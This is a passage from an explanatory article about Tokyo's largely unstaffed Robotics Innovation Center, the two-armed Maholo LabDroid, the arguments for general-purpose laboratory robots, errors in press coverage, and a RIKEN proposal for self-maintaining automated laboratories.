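# The Unstaffed Robot Laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo

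## What opened in Tokyo in April 2026

The Robotics Innovation Center (RIC) is a laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo, a national university in Japan, where robots grow living cells and carry out other experiments for medical research. It has been in full operation since 1 April 2026, with ten robots and no permanent human staff in the room. The best known is the Maholo LabDroid, a two-armed robot that uses the same laboratory tools as a person. The university plans to have around 2,000 robots by 2040 and hopes they will then do nearly all the work of a research project, from forming a hypothesis to testing it.

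Accounts of the opening give different months. According to the center's website, the Institute of Science Tokyo established the center on 1 October 2025, began full operation of the robot facility on 1 April 2026, and held an opening ceremony and a first symposium on 15 April. News of the opening reached other countries only in May. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported on the laboratory on 10 May, in a story that ran in Malaysia as Bernama's *Tokyo Unmanned Lab Opens With Robots At Work As Researchers Push AI* (2026), and many later accounts also put the opening in May.

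### The site, the people and the machines

The university is only a year older than its robot center. According to its old website, the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University on 1 October 2024 to form the Institute of Science Tokyo. The robots are on the medical side of the merged university, where they occupy the 20th floor of the M&D Tower on the Yushima campus in Tokyo's Bunkyo ward. The center's e-mail address still uses the initials of the old medical university.

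Keiichi Nakayama, a Distinguished Professor, directs the center. The deputy director, Genki Kanda, is a biologist with a doctorate from Osaka University. In 2020, Kanda worked in the Laboratory for Retinal Regeneration at RIKEN, a large national research institute. RIKEN's profile *Genki N. KANDA* (2020) describes Kanda's effort to "figure out how humans can work with robots". The Maholo robot that Kanda operated in the laboratory moved slowly because it was culturing cells.

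The university has also been hiring around the center. In *Job Opportunity*, a 2025 notice, the Institute of Science Tokyo sought an assistant professor for its Department of Robotic Science with experience of humanoid robots and liquid handlers, the machines that move measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates. It wanted someone who understood "hardware, software, operational procedures, and biology", which are broadly what it takes to set up a robot laboratory. The notice also mentions the department's work on large, fully automated facilities that coordinate many kinds of robot.

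It is unclear exactly what types of robots the ten are. Kyodo's account of their work begins "Using two arms, the robots can perform delicate tasks", which suggests that all ten have two arms. But the center's equipment list names the Maholo LabDroid, automated liquid-handling systems and "other experimental robots", alongside incubators and analytical instruments. A typical liquid handler moves a pipetting head on rails above a deck of plates and has no humanlike arms. Neither source divides the ten by type, and in May 2026 the website still described the installation as under way. The ten are probably of several kinds, including at least one Maholo.

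The center still has staff, who manage and operate the robots, train users and develop software for the facility.

### An ordinary day of cell culture

Most of the robots' work involves cell culture, the growing of living cells outside the body. The cells sit at the bottom of a plastic dish, or in the small wells of a plate, under a nutrient liquid called the medium. Between handlings they stay in an incubator, a cabinet that keeps human cells at body temperature in damp air with a little carbon dioxide. In the morning somebody takes out a plate and looks at it under a microscope. If the cells have used up their medium, they need fresh medium. If they have multiplied until they nearly cover the plastic, they need passaging, which means moving some of them to new plates to make room.

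*AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a series of essays on the Japanese site BioMed Circus about how AI will change the lives of biologists, describes the steps. The experimenter draws off the old medium, rinses the cells with a salt solution and adds trypsin, an enzyme that loosens them from the plastic. Once the cells come away, the experimenter stops the enzyme, collects the cells and spreads them over fresh plates, which go back into the incubator. Nearly all of this is pipetting, which means drawing up a measured volume of liquid, often less than a drop, and releasing it somewhere else. Trypsin is a reagent, a substance added to a sample to cause a change or detect one.

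The trypsin step can also go wrong. The written instructions may give three to five minutes, but the right time depends on the cell type and the condition of the cells that day. An experienced person watches through the microscope and stops the enzyme when the cells become round and begin to lift. They may also notice that the medium is an unusual colour or that the cells look somehow off. The essayist thinks exact volumes and times are easy to transfer to a machine and this kind of noticing is harder, although image recognition can take over part of it.

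The tasks Kyodo lists for the Tokyo robots match steps in such a day. Transferring fixed amounts of reagents is pipetting. Opening the doors of temperature-controlled equipment to put items in and take them out is the trip to the incubator. Cell culture, which the center has already programmed, combines these movements. A graduate student does the same work, including on Sundays, because cells keep growing over the weekend.

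Two kinds of cell recur in the history of the Maholo robot. Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells are ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, that researchers have reset by introducing a few genes, so that they can develop into any tissue of the body. Retinal pigment epithelial (RPE) cells form a pigmented layer that supports the retina at the back of the eye. Researchers can grow RPE cells from iPS cells and transplant them into patients with damaged retinas. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, a government body that funds research, lists RIKEN and Kobe City Eye Hospital among the institutions doing clinical research on this in *Significant Progress in Implementation of Cell Transplantation Medicine to the Society*. Turning iPS cells into RPE cells takes weeks of careful feeding and handling, so it is an obvious candidate for automation.

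### Why the university built it

Nakayama writes on the center's website that Japan's scientific workforce is shrinking along with its population, and wants to keep research going by applying the country's strong robotics industry to the life sciences. Nakayama also claims that precise and consistent robot work makes research more efficient and helps address the "long-standing reproducibility challenges" of biology. An experiment is reproducible if somebody who repeats it from its protocol, the step-by-step instructions, gets the same result. Nakayama adds that robots can take on long and complex experiments that are hard to do by hand, which leaves researchers free for more creative work.

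Many press accounts mention human error, a point that comes from the Kyodo report, which lists it alongside labour shortages as a problem facing research institutions. The center's argument about consistency overlaps with this but isn't quite the same, because two careful people can both follow a protocol correctly and still get different results if they work at different speeds or tilt the plate differently. JST describes the problem more broadly, saying that productivity and reproducibility vary with each person's speed and skill.

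Kanda had set out a longer list of reasons before the center existed, in *Humanoid Robots in Real-World Laboratories* (Kanda, 2025), an abstract for a meeting of the Chemical Society of Japan. That list also begins with data that other people cannot reproduce. The second reason is that modern instruments have increased repetitive handwork, because they let biologists run experiments on a much larger scale and somebody has to prepare all the samples. Kanda also cites the cost of protecting people who work with dangerous materials, and the expensive instruments and rooms that stand idle for part of every day.

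The last point helps explain why descriptions of the center emphasize round-the-clock work. Sasaki Lab, a research group, says on its website that the robots carry out experiments 24 hours a day, 365 days a year. Even a robot slower than a good technician could get more use out of an incubator or a microscope by also working at night. That would address the worry about labour and idle equipment, but it would not by itself improve reproducibility, because a robot can repeat a badly chosen step as faithfully as a good one. The center's website lists all these benefits as aims and gives no measurements of them.

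Press accounts tend to add a medical purpose. Sasaki Lab mentions drug discovery and research on hard-to-treat diseases. Parolari (2026), in *Laboratorio autónomo con robots*, an article for the Spanish edition of Gizmodo, lists cancer research and drug discovery among the applications that the Department of Robotic Science envisions. Nakayama described a broader ambition at the opening ceremony, where robots helped cut the ribbon: "We want to make Japan's science the best in the world."

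### Errors in the press reports

The most common mistake is the name of the university. Sereda's *A laboratory has opened in Japan where medical experiments are carried out* and Freiberger's *Japan’s Robot Lab Conducts Medical Experiments With Zero Human Staff* both place the center at Tokyo University of Science, a different institution. That university's professor emeritus Kenzo Soai shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2026, as News On Japan's *Tokyo University Professor Wins Nobel Prize in Chemistry* reported. Freiberger's summary also has "Tokyo University", which most readers will take to mean the University of Tokyo, a third institution. The confusion is understandable, because the name "Institute of Science Tokyo" was only eighteen months old when the laboratory opened and uses almost the same words as "Tokyo University of Science".

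The center also has more than one English name. Its Japanese name, used in *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, is ロボット未来創造センター, roughly "center for creating the future of robots". Sasaki Lab translates this as "Center for Robotic Future Creation", but the university's official English name for it is "Robotics Innovation Center".

The headline of El.kz's *Japan*, a Kazakh site's version of the story, overstates the facts by calling the laboratory a "world-first fully automated medicine lab". Kyodo's report does not make that claim, and the center is not fully automated, since its staff operate the machines and train the users. Automated medical laboratories are also not new in Japan, where a hospital built one for testing blood samples in the 1980s. JST uses the phrase "world's first" for a clean room in Kobe, not for this laboratory.

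The most consequential mix-up involves the Kobe work, because it can make the new laboratory appear to have already made discoveries. Freiberger's subheading describes the ten robots as doing "continuous stem cell and reagent research". According to Kyodo, the stem-cell work takes place at an eye hospital in Kobe that has its own Maholo, and the link to Tokyo is that researchers who worked with the robot in Kobe have joined the new center.

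Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN led the earlier project, which had its own JST funding from 2018 to 2024. Masayo Takahashi of Kobe City Eye Hospital was the main co-researcher in the full-scale phase, which began in 2020. The group used a Maholo to produce RPE cells from iPS cells. It also built the clean room, where the robot could prepare cells under the hygiene rules for clinical research. To test the room, the group checked for bacteria at 33 places inside and outside it, and grew iPS cells inside for ten days. Bacteria stayed within the limits at every location.

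An earlier ten-day run is easy to confuse with this one. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a robot system that ran for ten days without help, passaging cells, checking them under a microscope, predicting their growth and scheduling its own next steps. The system proved useful when COVID-19 restrictions closed the laboratory, so it predates the Tokyo opening by years. According to Kanda's abstract, the papers behind the robot itself, the self-scheduling culture system, the software-guided search for better culture conditions and the clean room were published between 2017 and 2023. They are good evidence of what a Maholo can do, but they don't describe any work done by the ten robots in Yushima.

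### Access for other researchers

The university intends the center to be a shared facility that other scientists can use much as they would book time on a large microscope. In principle, users can order an experiment from a fixed menu, ask the staff to adapt a robot's program to their project, or, if they already know how to run the robots, book time and operate them directly. The menu suits biologists who want cells and have no interest in robots.

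In May 2026 the center announced on its website a pilot program for the university's own researchers and outside users from universities and industry. The pilot was planned for the 2026 fiscal year, which runs from April 2026 to 31 March 2027. The university was still working out the fees, contracts and terms of use for outside users, and it warned that those based abroad might face extra procedures.

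There is no sign that the outside pilot had begun by the end of November. Parolari, writing on 28 November 2026, still describes remote orders from researchers around the world as a future plan, and software that would read the results and decide on the next experiment as the next step. The newer element in the article is the Living Laboratory, a project directed by Kanda and supported by JST, which is to bring experimental robots and AI agents together in one environment.

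## The Maholo LabDroid and the case for general-purpose robots

People can program a general-purpose laboratory robot for many kinds of experiment. Most laboratory machines are more specialized. A liquid handler, for example, has between one and 1,536 pipetting channels, and with enough of them it can fill every well of a plate at once. Thurow (2023), in *Strategies for automating analytical and bioanalytical laboratories*, describes liquid handlers as the simplest form of automation, good at processing many samples in parallel but usually limited to moving liquids.

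When an experiment involves more than pipetting, engineers often put a robot arm in the middle of a ring of machines. The arm carries a plate from the pipetting station to the shaker and then to the centrifuge, and the machines process the samples. Thurow distinguishes these systems from ones in which the central robot also works on the samples, for instance by opening tubes or holding a pipette. *Towards Robotic Laboratory Automation Plug & Play* (2021) cites a definition of a flexible robot that makes the same distinction.

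Some robots that drive around a building only fetch and carry. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes vehicles at CELISCA, a laboratory-automation center in Rostock, Germany, that carry plates and tubes between floors, using automatic doors and lifts. Other mobile robots have an arm and can do some of the experiment at each stop.

The Maholo LabDroid handles samples but does not move around the laboratory. Its developers call it a humanoid. Tohru Natsume of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), who led the project, defines a humanoid in September 2020 slides for the economy ministry as a robot that imitates skilled human movements "using same tools and equipment". A humanoid in this sense does not need legs. Maholo has none, and everything it uses must be within reach of its bench.

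### Two arms and a bench

A 2020 press release from RIKEN and JST describes the hardware as a two-armed industrial robot from Yaskawa Electric, surrounded by ordinary laboratory tools. Each arm has seven joints. According to Asian Robotics Review's *Robots & AI Advantage*, the torso also turns, which brings the total to 15.

Factory arms usually have six joints, according to GMA News' 2012 article *Japan-made lab android automates dangerous lab work*. An arm needs at least six to put its hand at any point and any angle within reach, because position and orientation each take three numbers to describe. A seventh joint lets the hand hold a tube still while the elbow swings out of the way, as a person can move an elbow while keeping a palm flat on a table. The extra joint helps Maholo work in confined spaces such as a laboratory bench, according to Tech Briefs. It also lets the robot raise both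 arms over its body to work on a high shelf, as Genki Kanda, now the center's deputy director, told RIKEN in 2020.

The arms are precise as well as flexible. Yaskawa's *Dual Arm Robot for Lab Automation* gives a repeatability of 0.1 mm for the CSDA10F, a laboratory robot that, like Maholo, has two arms and 15 joints. Yaskawa's specifications do not name Maholo, so the figure is only a guide to its precision.

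*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022) gives the best description of a working Maholo, which was used in Kobe to look for better ways of turning iPS cells into RPE cells. The robot stood in a booth with acrylic walls, a steel frame and three fans that filtered the air. The booth also held an incubator, pipettes, racks for tubes and plates, a heating block, a suction device for old medium, a sensor for pipette tips, a bin and a microscope. The racks and tip sensor came from the robot's maker, but a biologist could order most of the rest from a catalogue.

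The microscope was also a commercial model, but placing it inside the booth, within the robot's reach, meant that nobody had to come in to check the cells. The self-scheduling culture system that RIKEN and JST announced in 2020 used images taken every 12 hours to time each passage for when the cells covered 80% of the plastic.

### Programming the movements

The usual way to program an industrial robot is teaching and playback. Somebody moves the arm to each position it will need and saves the positions, which the robot then repeats exactly. A second article in the *Plug & Play* series (2022) reviews how laboratories do this by hand and proposes that manufacturers instead supply each instrument with a digital description of the positions a robot needs.

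Teaching two arms at once is much harder than teaching one. In The Worldfolio's *All-purpose robotics trials record ‘awesome’ results and success* (2016), Natsume said it was very difficult even for robot experts and impossible for scientists. The developers therefore moved most of the work to a computer. According to GMA News, they scanned laboratory tools in three dimensions and built a virtual bench, where a programmer could click where the hand should go and check that the arms would not collide. The developers also used data from AIST on how people move during experiments to work out what they thought was the ideal movement for each task, according to *バイオ関連作業用ヒト型汎用ロボット「まほろ」の開発*, a Japanese Cabinet Office sheet about a prize Maholo won in 2014.

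Biologists can then build a protocol from ready-made movements. Kanda's example of an instruction is "transfer 100 μL of liquid A to tube 2" (a microlitre, μL, is a thousandth of a millilitre). The command already specifies how to pick up the pipette, where to lower it and how fast to draw up the liquid.

All this relies on the real bench matching the programmed one. Kanda told RIKEN that plastic tubes and pipette tips vary slightly from batch to batch, and that the team had learned to compensate by adjusting the pressure or angle. Cords, hoses and paper were still difficult because they bend. Maholo does nothing without instructions from people or from software that people have connected to it, as the 2020 press release states.

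Maholo's pipettes show what it takes to give a robot human tools. A person sets the volume of an ordinary pipette by turning a small dial. Maholo could not easily do that, so Kanda and colleagues gave it nine pipettes with preset volumes: 3000, 1000, 450, 300, 200, 80, 30, 10 and 5 µL. The robot combined them to transfer other volumes. For 260 µL, it used the 200 µL pipette once and the 30 µL pipette twice.

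The researchers limited each combination to three, apparently meaning three strokes of a pipette. If so, some volumes were impossible. No three strokes add up to 150 µL, for example, so a protocol that called for this amount would have had to use 140 or 160 µL. Three strokes also take longer than one and give three chances for a small error. A person with an adjustable pipette would never work this way, but the workaround was good enough for the Kobe experiments.

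Maholo does have one clear advantage over a person here in record-keeping. A scientist rarely writes down how long a plate sat on the bench. Maholo's log lists each job with its start and end times, the number of commands and any errors. The software also stores sensor readings when a movement departs from the program.

Natsume gives error totals from the logs of the 185-day Kobe search in *ロボットとAIが拓くライフサイエンスの未来* (2020), a set of slides on robots, AI and the future of the life sciences. Out of 75,039 commands, 25 ended in an error and three stopped early, a success rate of 99.963%. The success rate for whole jobs, which is more useful for an experiment that takes 40 days, was 93.973%, with 22 of the 365 jobs failing. It was lower because an average job had about 200 commands, so even a tiny risk at each one added up.

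### From AIST to Robotic Biology Institute

AIST and Yaskawa were already showing the robot in 2012, when English-language reports spelled its name "Mahoro". Payne (2012) reported in *Mahoro performs dangerous lab work* that Nikkyo Technos was selling it and that drug companies and universities were using it. The developers then emphasized the danger of lab work, and wanted a robot to take over daily infection tests with virulent influenza and work with radioactive materials. They told reporters that they had tried special-purpose robots first, but that these became useless as soon as a procedure changed or the scientists moved to another project.

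By 2014, ten universities, hospitals and drug companies had a Maholo. The Cabinet Office sheet also mentions a plan to install 30 in Europe and the United States, including at a hospital affiliated with Harvard. In June 2016, Robotic Biology Institute (RBI) was founded with backing from AIST, JST and Yaskawa to develop and sell the robot. By 2020, Yaskawa owned all of the company. Natsume became RBI's chief scientific officer, so Natsume's case for general-purpose robots is also a case for the company's product.

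RBI hoped to sell 300 to 500 robots within about three years, according to an undated Asian Robotics Review article that seems to be from 2020. Natsume's slides from 2020 list only 20 in operation in Japan, eight years after the robot went on sale.

The idea behind the Tokyo center dates from the same period. Nozomu Yachie, then at the University of Tokyo, proposed the concept. Yachie and Natsume (2017), with collaborators including Kanda and Koichi Takahashi, set it out in *Robotic crowd biology with Maholo LabDroids*, a three-page paper published in Nature Biotechnology that April. RCAST's *Robotic crowd biology accelerates life science researches* (2017) describes a large laboratory shared by many humanoid robots and a range of instruments, which scientists would operate remotely over the internet.

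A diagram that Natsume credits to the paper adds an online archive of protocols. One researcher sends an experiment to the robot center and deposits the protocol, and another can download and rerun it. RBI had already tried something like this on a small scale. In 2016, Natsume described a project with six robots in six laboratories, in which one site programmed a difficult protocol and the other five downloaded it. Since all six had the same robot, they could share movements as well as written instructions, which laboratories that have built their own machines usually cannot do.

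### Natsume's argument

Natsume's 2020 slides begin with the claim that automating science with dedicated robots has mostly gone badly. The reasoning, put in order, is roughly this:

1. Dedicated machines automate separate steps. One cuts gels, another grows cells, and a third loads samples into a mass spectrometer.
2. People have to carry the work from one machine to the next, so the routine labour and the human errors remain.
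3. Joining the machines into a single automatic line rarely pays in biology. It costs hundreds of millions of yen and takes years for one protocol. A factory can recover the money by running the same process for a long time, but biologists use a great many protocols, most of them rarely, and keep changing even the established ones.
4. A robot that uses human tools can cover the gaps, because the equipment already exists and only the program has to change.

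Natsume concludes that versatility is the best solution for the life sciences. The slides also include the objection that hardly any general-purpose robot has ever created a market. Natsume responds partly by pointing to biology's unusual variety of protocols and partly by proposing a different purpose for the robot. Natsume thinks automation is not worth much if its only value is the wages saved minus the cost of buying and running the machine. The larger benefit would come from turning vague instructions such as "gently" or "quickly" into exact movements that anyone could reuse.

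Good evidence supports the claim that people still carry materials to and from automated machines. Thurow finds that measuring instruments are now highly automated, but that people still prepare samples mostly by hand, bring samples and supplies to automated systems, and take away the waste. Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, also says that most automated platforms need somebody to set up reagents, move plates and clean up. JST's *ロボティックバイオロジーによる生命科学の加速*, a summary of Takahashi's project, calls this linking work the bottleneck in automating whole experiments. It also lists Tecan's Japanese subsidiary as a partner, so the last two sources are not entirely independent of each other.

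However, Thurow describes the supply problem as a weakness of every automation concept, including two-armed robots. Maholo can use human tools that are a metre apart, such as a pipette and an incubator, but it cannot fetch anything from the next room. In Kobe, people prepared the tubes of medium for the robot, and after some steps they moved the plates to an incubator outside the booth and brought them back the next day. People also have to restock, clean and fix errors, work that *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) groups as "care".

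The claim about cost and variety is partly right. *OSCAR*, a 2026 paper on an open-source laboratory robot, makes a similar argument about university laboratories, where protocols are diverse and grants are short, so a specialized platform can be obsolete within a few years. It adds that proprietary reagents and service contracts can cost as much as the machine. But dedicated equipment is more adaptable than Natsume's slides imply. Thurow describes a liquid handler, fitted with a centrifuge, shakers and a purification unit, that measured vitamin D in up to 96 blood samples. With minor changes, it could measure the active compound of cannabis in blood, saliva or urine.

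Thurow is more optimistic that human tools let a robot take over a human protocol than the people who have moved protocols to Maholo. Thurow writes that two-armed robots make a one-to-one translation possible, with no change to the existing procedure. Kanda and colleagues had to change several things, including the use of a centrifuge, the counting of cells and the speed of movement. When they copied the manual protocol as closely as they could, the robot completed it without errors, but the yield of RPE cells was too low. Kanda had also told RIKEN in 2020 that moving an experiment to Maholo took a team with knowledge of robotics, software and biology. So the fourth step of the argument holds for the equipment, but "only the program has to change" understates the work involved.

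### Price, speed and throughput

Maholo has no public list price. Asian Robotics Review reports a unit cost of $890,000. The Cabinet Office sheet gives total sales of ¥200 million for the first ten sites, or about ¥20 million per site, which was less than $200,000 at the exchange rate of the time. It is unclear why the figures differ so much. The later price may include more of the surrounding equipment, or some early customers may have paid less than the full price.

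At around 2020 exchange rates, $890,000 was roughly ¥95 million, well below the hundreds of millions that Natsume quotes for automating a single protocol. A laboratory that would otherwise have commissioned a custom line might therefore save money with a Maholo, but few laboratories are in that position. Most would compare it with a technician and a liquid handler, and it may look less attractive there, because Thurow finds that flexible systems generally cost significantly more than single-application systems and usually process fewer samples.

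The 2012 reports repeated the developers' claim that the robot took half as long as a person in a test that involved copying DNA, but nobody outside the project appears to have published a timed comparison of Maholo with a technician or a liquid handler. The closest outside work comes from CELISCA in Rostock, which Thurow heads. *Analytical Measurements and Efficient Process Generation Using a Dual–Arm Robot* (Fleischer, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that used electronic pipettes to prepare samples for chemical analysis, but the robot was not a Maholo. According to Yaskawa's *Robot-based laboratory automation at CELISCA*, CELISCA has one of the company's two-armed robots on permanent loan, so it is not completely independent.

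Thurow explains that such robots tend to be slow because they do nearly everything themselves, one action after another. The robot therefore sets the pace of a two-armed system, whereas the slowest instrument sets the pace in a ring of machines served by a carrier arm. In Kobe, Maholo had to handle the six wells of a plate in turn, so it could not treat them all with the cell-loosening enzyme for the same length of time. Treatment times differed from well to well in steps of three minutes. A liquid handler with several adjustable channels could have reached a number of wells at once.

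Speed may not matter much for growing cells, though. Maholo worked for 995 hours during the 185-day Kobe search, or about 22% of the time. For most of the remaining time, the cells were in an incubator, and a faster robot would not have made them grow faster.

Natsume's case for general-purpose robots is harder to make for mass testing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Natsume proposed using Maholo for PCR tests, which detect a virus by copying its genetic material. The slides compare Maholo with Roche's cobas 8800, a dedicated machine that could deliver 960 results in eight hours. Natsume objected that the cobas accepted only its own test kits, had to be imported when every country wanted one, and would stand idle whenever cases fell. A Maholo could use other kits and return to cancer diagnosis afterwards.

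The proposal was to process 2,000 to 4,000 samples a day for a small initial investment. This throughput was planned, not measured, and the proposal does not give the number of robots needed. For the largest scale, Natsume wanted to move slow steps, such as opening the tubes, from Maholo to separate dedicated machines, so even this proposal did not rely entirely on a general-purpose robot.

### Robots on wheels

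In the slides, Natsume also cites a success in chemistry, where a robot found a better photocatalyst (a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction). This is apparently the University of Liverpool's robot chemist, which Burger, Maffettone and colleagues presented in *A mobile robotic chemist* in 2020. It has one arm on a wheeled base and drives between laboratory instruments. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days.

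According to the slides, the system explored reaction conditions more than 1,000 times faster than a person. If that figure compares experiments per day, it implies that a person takes nearly twelve days per experiment, so it is probably not a fair measure of the robot's manual speed.

The Liverpool robot supports only part of Natsume's argument. It shows how much a laboratory can gain when a robot carries work between machines, but it does not need two arms or a pipette designed for people, because automatic instruments do most of the measuring and dispensing. Thurow cites it as an example of mobile robots taking over transport, which a robot at a fixed bench leaves to people.

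Newer designs try to combine the two. In 2025, *Reliable and robust robotic handling of microplates via computer vision* introduced SIMO, which has two arms on a mobile base. Unlike Maholo, SIMO drives around, and its position is known only to within 50 mm, which is wider than five wells of a standard 96-well plate, so playing back recorded positions would not work. SIMO uses a camera on one wrist to find the plate, then touches it with a probe to measure its exact position.

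*A mobile robot bridging manual and automated bioscientific workflows* describes LARS, another, smaller design from 2025. This prototype for small research laboratories has one six-joint arm on a trolley, and its hand combines several tools, including a plate gripper and an electronic pipette. An electronic pipette sets its volume with a motor, so a robot that can control one doesn't need a rack of nine pipettes. LARS lacks a second arm and looks less like a person, but its pipette suits a robot better.

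| Design | Movement | Tools | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handler | Pipetting head on rails above a deck | Built-in channels, up to 1,536 | Does little besides move liquids |
| Ring of machines with a carrier arm | Arm passes samples between fixed stations | Each station has its own | Slowest instrument sets the pace |
| Maholo | Two seven-joint arms at a fixed bench | Ordinary pipettes, plates and incubator | Works in sequence, only within reach |
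| Liverpool robot | One arm on a wheeled base | Automatic instruments around the room | Depends on those instruments |
| SIMO | Two arms on a wheeled base | Grippers, camera and touch probe | Must locate each plate after driving |
| LARS | One six-joint arm on a trolley | Multi-tool hand with electronic pipette | Still a prototype |

Yaskawa is also looking beyond teaching and playback. In July 2026, in *MOTOMAN NEXT AI Robot's Agentic Robot System Powered by Gemini Robotics*, the company announced a robot that uses a Google DeepMind model to assess its surroundings and work out its own procedure. This could help with bent hoses and misplaced tubes. But a robot that works out its own procedure may not repeat its movements exactly, which might weaken one of Maholo's selling points.

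Natsume never expected a humanoid to do everything alone, and in both sets of slides the next task is to have it share work with liquid handlers and dedicated robots. Takahashi's group has begun this with LabCode, a language for writing protocols that different machines can follow, and has run a LabCode protocol on a Maholo, as JST reports in *研究者を単純作業の繰り返しから開放し、より創造的な研究開発へ*. The center in Tokyo is installing liquid handlers alongside its Maholo, so it could try the same division of labour with more machines, for example by having a liquid handler fill the plates and Maholo open the incubator door.

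## What "no human staff" means

A liquid handler and a Maholo could divide up a job like this with nobody in the room. Somebody would still have had to fill the bottles, write the programs and book the machines. "No human staff" is an ambiguous description of such a laboratory, because it can mean any of four things:

1. Nobody is in the room while an experiment runs.
2. Nobody has the job of looking after the robots.
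3. Nobody decides which experiments to do.
4. Nobody is responsible for the results, or for what goes wrong.

News reports tend to imply much more than that the room has no people in it. Bernama mentions ten robots and "no human staff". Tech Briefs says the center works "autonomously without a human operating staff". Freiberger has "Zero Human Staff" in the headline and describes robots handling complex experiments "while human researchers sleep at home".

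The evidence supports only the claim that the Tokyo laboratory's room has no staff, in the sense that nobody works there permanently. People presumably still go in to load supplies and take samples out. The center's staff look after the robots, and people still choose the experiments, because software to pick the next one was only a plan in late November 2026. There is also no sign that the university has given up responsibility for the work.

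*AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* also warns that people still have to look after an unstaffed laboratory. Reagents run out, and usually nobody notices until someone comes to work the next morning.

### The work that remains

Kanda, the center's deputy director, co-wrote the fullest description of this work, a paper published in the journal Digital Discovery in August 2025 with Koji Ochiai of RIKEN as first author. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* uses "care" to mean everything people do to keep automated experiments going, and divides it into planning and operation.

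Planning starts with turning the aim of an experiment into instructions that a machine can follow. Somebody has to fit those instructions to the equipment, for example by splitting a 200 µL transfer into two of 100 µL because the machine cannot transfer more at once. They also have to schedule the reagents and check that the machines are free. Operation covers setting up, restocking, watching for trouble, dealing with bubbles and failed pipetting, and cleaning up afterwards.

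An experiment that follows a published protocol still needs planning, because the protocol does not describe the particular laboratory where it will be run. Two laboratories can need different robot instructions for the same protocol, since they have different equipment and keep things in different places. When an experiment is new, operators refine the robot's program by trial and error until they trust it, and then they have good reason not to change it.

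According to the paper, this is why automated laboratories mostly do repetitive work, such as screening large numbers of samples. Running one protocol a thousand times takes much less planning than running a thousand protocols once each. This complicates Natsume's case for general-purpose robots, which is based on the variety of experiments in biology. A robot that uses human tools may save a laboratory from buying a new machine for each protocol, but each new protocol still needs its own planning.

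A preprint of the paper lists 14 stages in the plan for one experiment, a four-week search for the key step in turning iPS cells into RPE cells. The 13th stage is "run the robot".

The planners begin with nine plates, three wells of cells on each and four kinds of medium, and calculate that they need 600 mL of medium. Then they check the robot's bookings, the staff's schedules, the stock of tubes and the budget. The outside company that will analyse the samples tells them it needs four wells. The budget allows five, so they redo the estimates for five and find they need 1,000 mL of medium. They try to avoid sampling on weekends, arrange for staff to take the samples from the robot, and tell the robot's other users.

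None of this is difficult, but mistakes are easy to make because a change to one number affects nearly all the others. For example, a list in the preprint gives the total of 9, 7, 4 and 2 tubes of medium as 23 instead of 22.

### Adding 2 mL of medium

The paper also has a much smaller example. A user with an automatic pipetting machine wants to add 2 mL of medium to every well of a plate. Today that person has to:

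1. check when the machine is free;
2. reserve it;
3. prepare tubes of medium;
4. put the tubes and the plate on the machine's deck;
5. write and run a program that matches the positions of the tubes.

A six-well plate needs only 12 mL of liquid in total, which a technician could add by hand in a minute or two. The machine does the pipetting but leaves five other tasks to a person. For one plate, this kind of automation probably takes longer than working by hand. It becomes worthwhile when there are many plates or when the medium needs changing overnight.

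The paper's solution is self-maintainability, a laboratory's ability to keep itself in working order as supplies run low, equipment wears out and things go wrong. A scientist could then give a broad instruction, such as replacing the medium when the cells reach 80% density, without knowing where the tubes are.

The paper proposes a general ability to recognize the state of the laboratory and adapt to it, with the work divided among four pieces of software. It rejects automating each chore separately because an engineer would have to start again for each new experiment. For example, an engineer could program the robot to check every place a tube of ethanol might be, but the next experiment would have different tubes and places.

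The request for 2 mL of medium would go first to the requirement manager, which has a chat-like interface. It treats each request as incomplete and prompts the user for missing details, such as a deadline or which samples have priority.

The labware manager keeps track of the objects in the laboratory, using cameras and a record of what has happened. If a tube drops out of a camera's view, the software treats the tube as still being where it last appeared. When a robot dispenses reagent, the software subtracts that amount from the tube's recorded volume. For this request, the manager would help find and reserve a pipetting machine and some tubes of medium.

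The central manager makes the plan. The paper envisions a generative AI model that would estimate the supplies needed, check whether they are available and try another plan if they are not, much as the human planners did when the number of wells rose from three to five.

The device manager turns the plan into commands for particular machines. A robot arm would carry the plate and tubes to the pipetting machine, which would then add the medium. A tube might not be exactly where the plan places it, so the commands would have to be able to specify any position in space. Teaching and playback alone could not do this, because it repeats recorded positions.

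The third of today's five steps is still needed in this version, because the software reserves tubes that somebody or something must already have filled with medium. In an appendix, the robot would also ask a person to bring supplies or take away waste, check what arrived, and ask again if it was wrong. So although the paper describes an ideal laboratory that needs no human intervention, its example of how to build one still relies on people for restocking and waste removal.

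### A proposal without an experiment

The paper is a design proposal with no data, code or experimental results, and nobody built the four managers for it. Three of its nine authors, Ochiai, Kazunari Kaizu and Koichi Takahashi, are inventors on RIKEN's patents or patent applications on self-maintainability. Kanda is not among the inventors. A fourth author works for Yaskawa, which makes Maholo's hardware. These interests give more reason for caution about the remedy than about the diagnosis, which fits what Thurow and Tecan report about other automated systems.

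Reliability is the hardest part of the remedy. The appendix suggests controlling the robots with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. As evidence that such models are practical, it cites a project in which robots learned six delicate tasks, such as slotting in a battery, from about ten minutes or 50 demonstrations of each, and succeeded 80–90% of the time.

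That is impressive for so little training, but not reliable enough for a night of cell culture. If each action succeeds 90% of the time and the robot cannot retry, a sequence of ten actions will succeed only about 35% of the time. Maholo's preprogrammed commands in Kobe were far more reliable, and some jobs still failed. Newer models may well do better, and a robot that noticed its mistakes could correct many of them. Still, a laboratory that gave up playback for flexibility would at first have less programming to do beforehand but more errors to fix.

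### Eight days of cell culture

The best evidence that software can take over some of this work is the self-scheduling culture system that RIKEN and JST announced in 2020. *A Variable Scheduling Maintenance Culture Platform for Mammalian Cells* (Ochiai, Motozawa et al., 2021) describes a Maholo connected to software that determined when to passage cells.

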